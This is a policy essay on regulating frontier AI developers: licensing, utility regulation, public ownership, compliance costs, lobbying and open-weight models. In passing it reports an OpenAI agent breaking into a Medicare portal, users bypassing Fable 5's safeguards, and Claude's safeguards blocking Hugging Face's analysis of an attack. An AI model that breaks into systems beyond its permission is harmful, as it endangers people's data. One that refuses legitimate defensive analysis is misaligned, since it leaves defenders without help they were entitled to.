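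Common standards should set a minimum and leave every developer free to exceed it or to criticize a rival's safeguards. Smaller developers and makers of open-weight models should be able to join, see how the tests work and challenge a requirement they think is designed to exclude them. An outside body should publish each company's results, because an average could conceal one member's carelessness.

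If a danger requires developers to halt work together, a public authority should order or approve the halt after hearing from outsiders. The order should specify the danger, the models covered, the test for resuming work and an expiry date. The companies would supply evidence and could argue for a limit, but they wouldn't set it among themselves.

These rules would also prevent developers from protecting one another before protecting the public. If OpenAI had wanted to warn Anthropic and Google in August about how its agent broke into the Medicare portal, it would have had to tell the Australians then too, instead of waiting until September.

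## Would licensing or public ownership restrain the leading developers or entrench them?

An authority can order developers to halt only if the law gives it that power, and no American agency clearly has it. Three forms of control would go further than disclosure rules. Under licensing, a company needs permission to train or release a model above a certain level. Under utility regulation, the government allows a market to have few suppliers but controls the access and quality they offer, and perhaps their prices. Under public provision, the government itself owns computing capacity, shares in the developers or a laboratory. Any of these could restrain the leading developers, but a company with a licence, a guaranteed return or the government among its shareholders may also be harder to displace.

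### Permission to release a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes one of the most detailed cases for licensing, which would cover his own company. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which are essential but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants outsiders to test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

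Anthropic's (2026) policy framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, provided that their annual AI revenue is above $500 million or their yearly research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. To prevent favouritism, Anthropic suggests that the enforcing agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and perhaps only through a court.

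OpenAI's proposal is weaker because its outside evaluator couldn't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal is much stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that her framework would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, and smaller ones to get one from a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years and get approval for each high-risk system. Jayapal has not yet introduced the framework as a bill.

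A licensing agency would have to rely on imperfect tests. Suppose 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test fails 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. For every 100 models tested, the agency would block an average of 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe. An easier test would block fewer safe models but let more dangerous ones through.

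A release licence also comes too late to prevent accidents during training and testing, when most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened. A licence to train would cover those stages, but the agency would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. It could more realistically inspect the developer's security and set conditions for the tests.

The United States has no official licensing system for frontier AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers show their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release, but expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Officials have nonetheless already decided who may use certain models. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, though it had no specific authority to block a release. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration,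 called this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). The Commerce Department had used its export-control powers to give Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreigners from using Fable 5, after reports that users could bypass its safeguards (Mondaq, *License To Model*). Officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass them, which security experts thought might be impossible. Two weeks later, officials restored partial access to Mythos 5 (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By then Altman had told his staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer (thezvi, *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually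 Access GPT-5.6*).

Anthropic was fighting the government in court at the time over limits on military use of its models. The later intervention at OpenAI suggests that officials weren't simply punishing Anthropic, but outsiders can't check whether the two companies got equal treatment. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that as late as October the administration had not published its framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered. Secret criteria favour companies with good political connections, which newcomers usually lack.

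Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government less power but on a clearer legal basis. Developers would have to let federal experts examine their most capable models, but could release them without approval or fixes, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Officials could therefore be unable to stop the release of a model they knew was dangerous.

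### Treating developers like utilities

Vipra and Korinek make the economic case for utility regulation. If only one or a few companies can supply the most capable models, customers can't punish bad service by leaving. A regulator would therefore set standards for safety, privacy and reliability, require equal access, and keep prices reasonable. It could also make these duties conditions of an operating licence.

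Regulators traditionally limit a utility's annual revenue to

R = C + rK

where C is its running costs and depreciation, K the capital it has invested, and r the return the regulator allows. In the earlier natural-monopoly example, a single firm selling 5 billion units broke even at $4 each. The regulator would set that price, provided the firm's costs already included the return on capital. If an unregulated monopolist could charge $10, customers would save $30 billion.

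In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out a flaw in rate-of-return regulation, which limits a company's profit to a percentage of the capital it invests. If the regulator allows a return of 10 per cent and the company can raise money at 8 per cent, every extra $10 billion data centre adds $200 million a year to its profit, even if customers don't need it. In AI, the rule would reward developers for building the computing capacity that speeds up the race. A fixed price cap removes this incentive, but a company under a cap can raise its profit by cutting safety tests. Both methods are also hard to apply to models that become obsolete within months.

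No major government sets prices for frontier models, as regulators often do for utilities. Jayapal's framework includes another tool of utility regulation: a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. This rule could split Google, but the framework doesn't define an "AI company", so it is unclear exactly which businesses would have to separate.

Utility regulators have sometimes protected the company they were supposed to control. AT&T once forbade its telephone customers to attach other companies' devices. One was the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission accepted AT&T's argument that the cup harmed the telephone service. A court overturned the decision a year later. An AI developer could similarly claim that a rival's software made its model unsafe, and a regulator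 that depended on the developer for technical advice might believe it.

### Public computers, shares and laboratories

Public computing capacity is the mildest form of public provision. In January 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national research resource for AI, and a small pilot began a year later. Anthropic spent more than twice the proposed six-year total on computing for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026. A budget of the size proposed could pay for independent tests and university research, but not for a public competitor at the frontier.

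Other governments have larger plans. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes India's public computing programme and the European Union's "AI factories". Switzerland's federal universities have gone further and trained their own open model, Apertus, released in 2025. Its training used fewer than the 10²⁵ operations at which Anthropic's proposed rules would start. Public computing can also strengthen the existing suppliers, because governments will probably buy many of the chips or cloud services they need from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

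Both the left and the Trump administration support government shareholdings in AI companies. According to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*, Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to hold 50 per cent of the big AI companies. In July, OpenAI was considering giving the US government 5 per cent, according to Chivers's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026). NDTV Profit's *State As AI Shareholder* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and his colleagues have also proposed a public investment vehicle with a minority stake in each leading developer.

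In 2025 the American government converted $11.1 billion of funding into a stake of nearly 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, without board seats (Thubron, in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). By June 2026 the shares were worth about $50 billion, according to Dolan. The public can make a lot of money from such a stake but gets no new access to a company's safety records. Sanders's plan includes board positions, so it would give the government much more control.

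Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warns that a government that both owns and regulates a company may hesitate to enforce safety rules. If a safety order reduced the value of a $1 trillion developer by a tenth, a government would lose $5 billion on a 5 per cent stake and $50 billion on a 50 per cent stake. The US government already has a similar interest because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, so a small stake might not change its incentives much.

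The tobacco settlement gave American states a financial interest in an industry they regulated. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company said it might then be unable to make its next settlement payment to the states. More than 30 state attorneys general asked for a smaller bond, although many of their states had sued the company a few years earlier.

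A government's board seats don't guarantee good oversight. The German state of Lower Saxony had 20 per cent of Volkswagen's votes and two seats on its supervisory board throughout the years the company cheated on emissions tests, but outsiders exposed the cheating.

The most ambitious form of public provision is a single public laboratory. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international one that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, so it would have no commercial reason to race. No such laboratory exists, and it would work only if every country with enough chips stopped its own companies from developing AI this advanced. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress instead recommended a national programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a programme could make a race between countries worse.

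A public laboratory can also hide harm. In December 1949, the US government's plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding area in a secret military experiment. Residents learned of it in 1986. A private owner would have had no more reason to tell them, but a government can also use secrecy laws to stop employees and courts from disclosing what happened.

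### Three cases of rules and concentration

Critics of AI safety rules often claim both that compliance costs fall harder on small firms and that large firms shape the rules to produce that effect, which is a form of regulatory capture. These claims need separate evidence, because a law can hurt newcomers even if no large company helped write it.

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, provides good evidence for the first claim. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside suppliers whose technology they used for advertising, analytics and other services. Within a week of the law taking effect in May 2018, the websites' use of suppliers for European visitors had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google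 and Facebook gained relative share.

The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The study counts websites rather than revenue, so it doesn't measure how much money the large suppliers gained. It also shows that small firms can lose customers even if they can afford to comply, because a cautious customer may prefer a big supplier when the law is new.

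The 1998 tobacco settlement was designed to be harder on newcomers. The large companies raised prices to pay for it, so a new manufacturer without those payments could undercut them. Existing small companies that joined within 90 days paid nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share, or 125 per cent of their 1997 share if that was higher, but later entrants got no exemption. Nearly every state also made companies outside the settlement put money aside for 25 years against possible lawsuits. The amount began at about 19 cents a pack and rose to about 38 cents in 2007, before adjusting for inflation.

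The settlement gave states a strong reason to enforce this. If the participating companies' market share fell more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, their payments could fall by 3 per cent for each further point. A seven-point loss could thus cut payments by

3 × (7 − 2) = 15 per cent

but a state that passed and diligently enforced the law for outsiders kept its full share. Small manufacturers still grew from a few per cent of the market to more than 10 per cent by 2003, partly because companies that sold in only a few states could get most of their deposits back. The states then closed that loophole. A charge on every pack can be fair, since a new company's cigarettes are just as harmful, but the exemption for existing firms has no such health justification.

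Philip Morris's support for the Tobacco Control Act of 2009 is closer to the second claim. The company sold about half of America's cigarettes, and its main rivals opposed the act. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The act restricted advertising, which a new brand needs more than Marlboro does. It also required government permission for new products unless they were substantially equivalent to one on sale in February 2007.

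But leading health groups also supported the act, because it gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco for the first time. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that both wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales. Philip Morris's share has since fallen to a little below half, so the act didn't help the company take over the market, though it may have slowed its decline. Self-interested support is a reason to examine a law carefully, but the law may still save lives.

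### What compliance would cost an AI developer

Suppose a developer must spend $20 million a year on tests, reports and outside auditors, whatever its size. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for companies that earn less than $500 million.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Share without exemption | Share with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its November 2026 run rate | $81 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |
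| Company just above the threshold | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Startup | $50 million | 40% | 0% |

The exemption removes the problem for the startup but creates another at the threshold. If a company keeps 10 per cent of its revenue as profit before compliance costs, it makes about $50 million when its revenue is just below $500 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it needs $700 million of revenue to make $50 million again. A levy that rose gradually with revenue could pay for the same tests without this sudden increase in costs.

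A draft federal law from June had the same $500 million threshold as the California and New York laws and would have required audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which had not yet had a committee hearing by September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Jayapal's framework has no such threshold for chartering.

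Compliance is a small part of the cost of reaching the frontier for a newcomer. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research would come under Anthropic's proposed rules even if it had no revenue, but a compliance cost of $20 million would be only 2 per cent of that budget. The share could be much larger if evaluators are expensive. An opinion article in The American Conservative puts Anthropic's contract with Accenture, one of its evaluators, at $1 billion over five years. A contract of that size would take $200 million a year, or a fifth of the newcomer's budget.

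Licensing delays may matter more than fees. If a model sells for only six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during the review, while a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. The licensing agency could reduce this disadvantage by setting a firm deadline for reviews and helping first-time applicants.

### Who shapes the rules?

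AI developers' lobbying has grown quickly. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The figures aren't fully comparable because Nvidia uses a different accounting method. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

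Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million (Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*). These sums are small for such companies, given that Anthropic earned its third-quarter lobbying budget in about 17 minutes.

Lobbying reports also leave out most election spending. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that wants stronger rules, so the developers don't all want the same law.

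Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that lobbying figures do not show which side a company took on a bill or whether it got the outcome it wanted. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the *Financial Times* that the lobbying aimed as much to deter regulation as to seek government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Companies that want fewer rules could still have captured the process, but that would leave the public with weak rules without adding barriers for newcomers.

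The laws that have passed fit that pattern better. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Those laws add little burden for the leaders, who already do what they require. The newsletter AI Central similarly complains that if Congress turned the White House accord into law, the six companies that signed it would already have the required teams and committees, while smaller competitors would have to build them.

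Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026. Ma reports that he called it a "false choice" to say society must either concentrate AI through regulation or distribute it widely. In the full post, archived by The Code, he compared good regulation to courts, which can protect weak people from powerful ones. He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that Anthropic had objected to a lower threshold in the earlier SB 1047. The tests Anthropic wants would also be stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

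The thresholds are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden startups, but they help a well-funded challenger less, since it would face the full rules just as it became a threat to the leaders. Amodei also supports a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry. If the largest developers paid for and staffed such a body, it could easily adopt their views of what is safe.

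Critics reply that rules often grow after companies have accepted them in principle. The investor David Sacks says that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) counters in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to letting drug companies design the approval process for the generic drugs that compete with theirs. It treats restrictions on open models as the plan's first pillar.

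### Open-weight models

Size thresholds don't solve the problem for open-weight developers, because the best open models are close to the frontier and cost enough to exceed the thresholds. In July 2026, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 approached the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then urged Washington not to restrict such models, but Anthropic didn't sign the appeal, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia has its own interest in open models because it sells the chips that run them.

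Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He said banning American companies from using these models would protect Anthropic from competition without stopping criminals. He wants the same mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The same test can still favor closed models over open ones. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if a model "as deployed" posed a significant catastrophic risk despite its safeguards. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking. The closed model passes because its developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers, while the open model fails because anyone who downloads it can remove its filters. The government also can't reverse an open release once people have copies. Because open models limit what closed developers can charge, closed developers would gain from this rule even if its only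 purpose were safety.

Open models can also help defenders. During the July attack, Claude's safeguards prevented Hugging Face from using the model to analyse what the agents had done, so the company turned to the open model GLM, according to The American Conservative. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had earlier accused Anthropic of using a warning about an AI-powered cyberattack to get open models restricted. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he told a senator, Fortune reported. Meta had published open models, so LeCun also had an interest in the outcome.

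Whether and when an agency should let developers publish a model's parameters may depend on the danger. For hacking, an agency could let a developer offer a model through its own servers first and publish the parameters after companies had fixed the flaws the model could find. Waiting a few months would do less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences can take years. An agency could also consider how much a model adds to what people can already do with published ones, so that it didn't block an American model that is no more dangerous than one already available from China.

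A national licence has limited reach because Washington can stop American developers from publishing models, but not Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. If only American open-weight developers needed permission, criminals could download a Chinese model instead, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have fewer domestic rivals.
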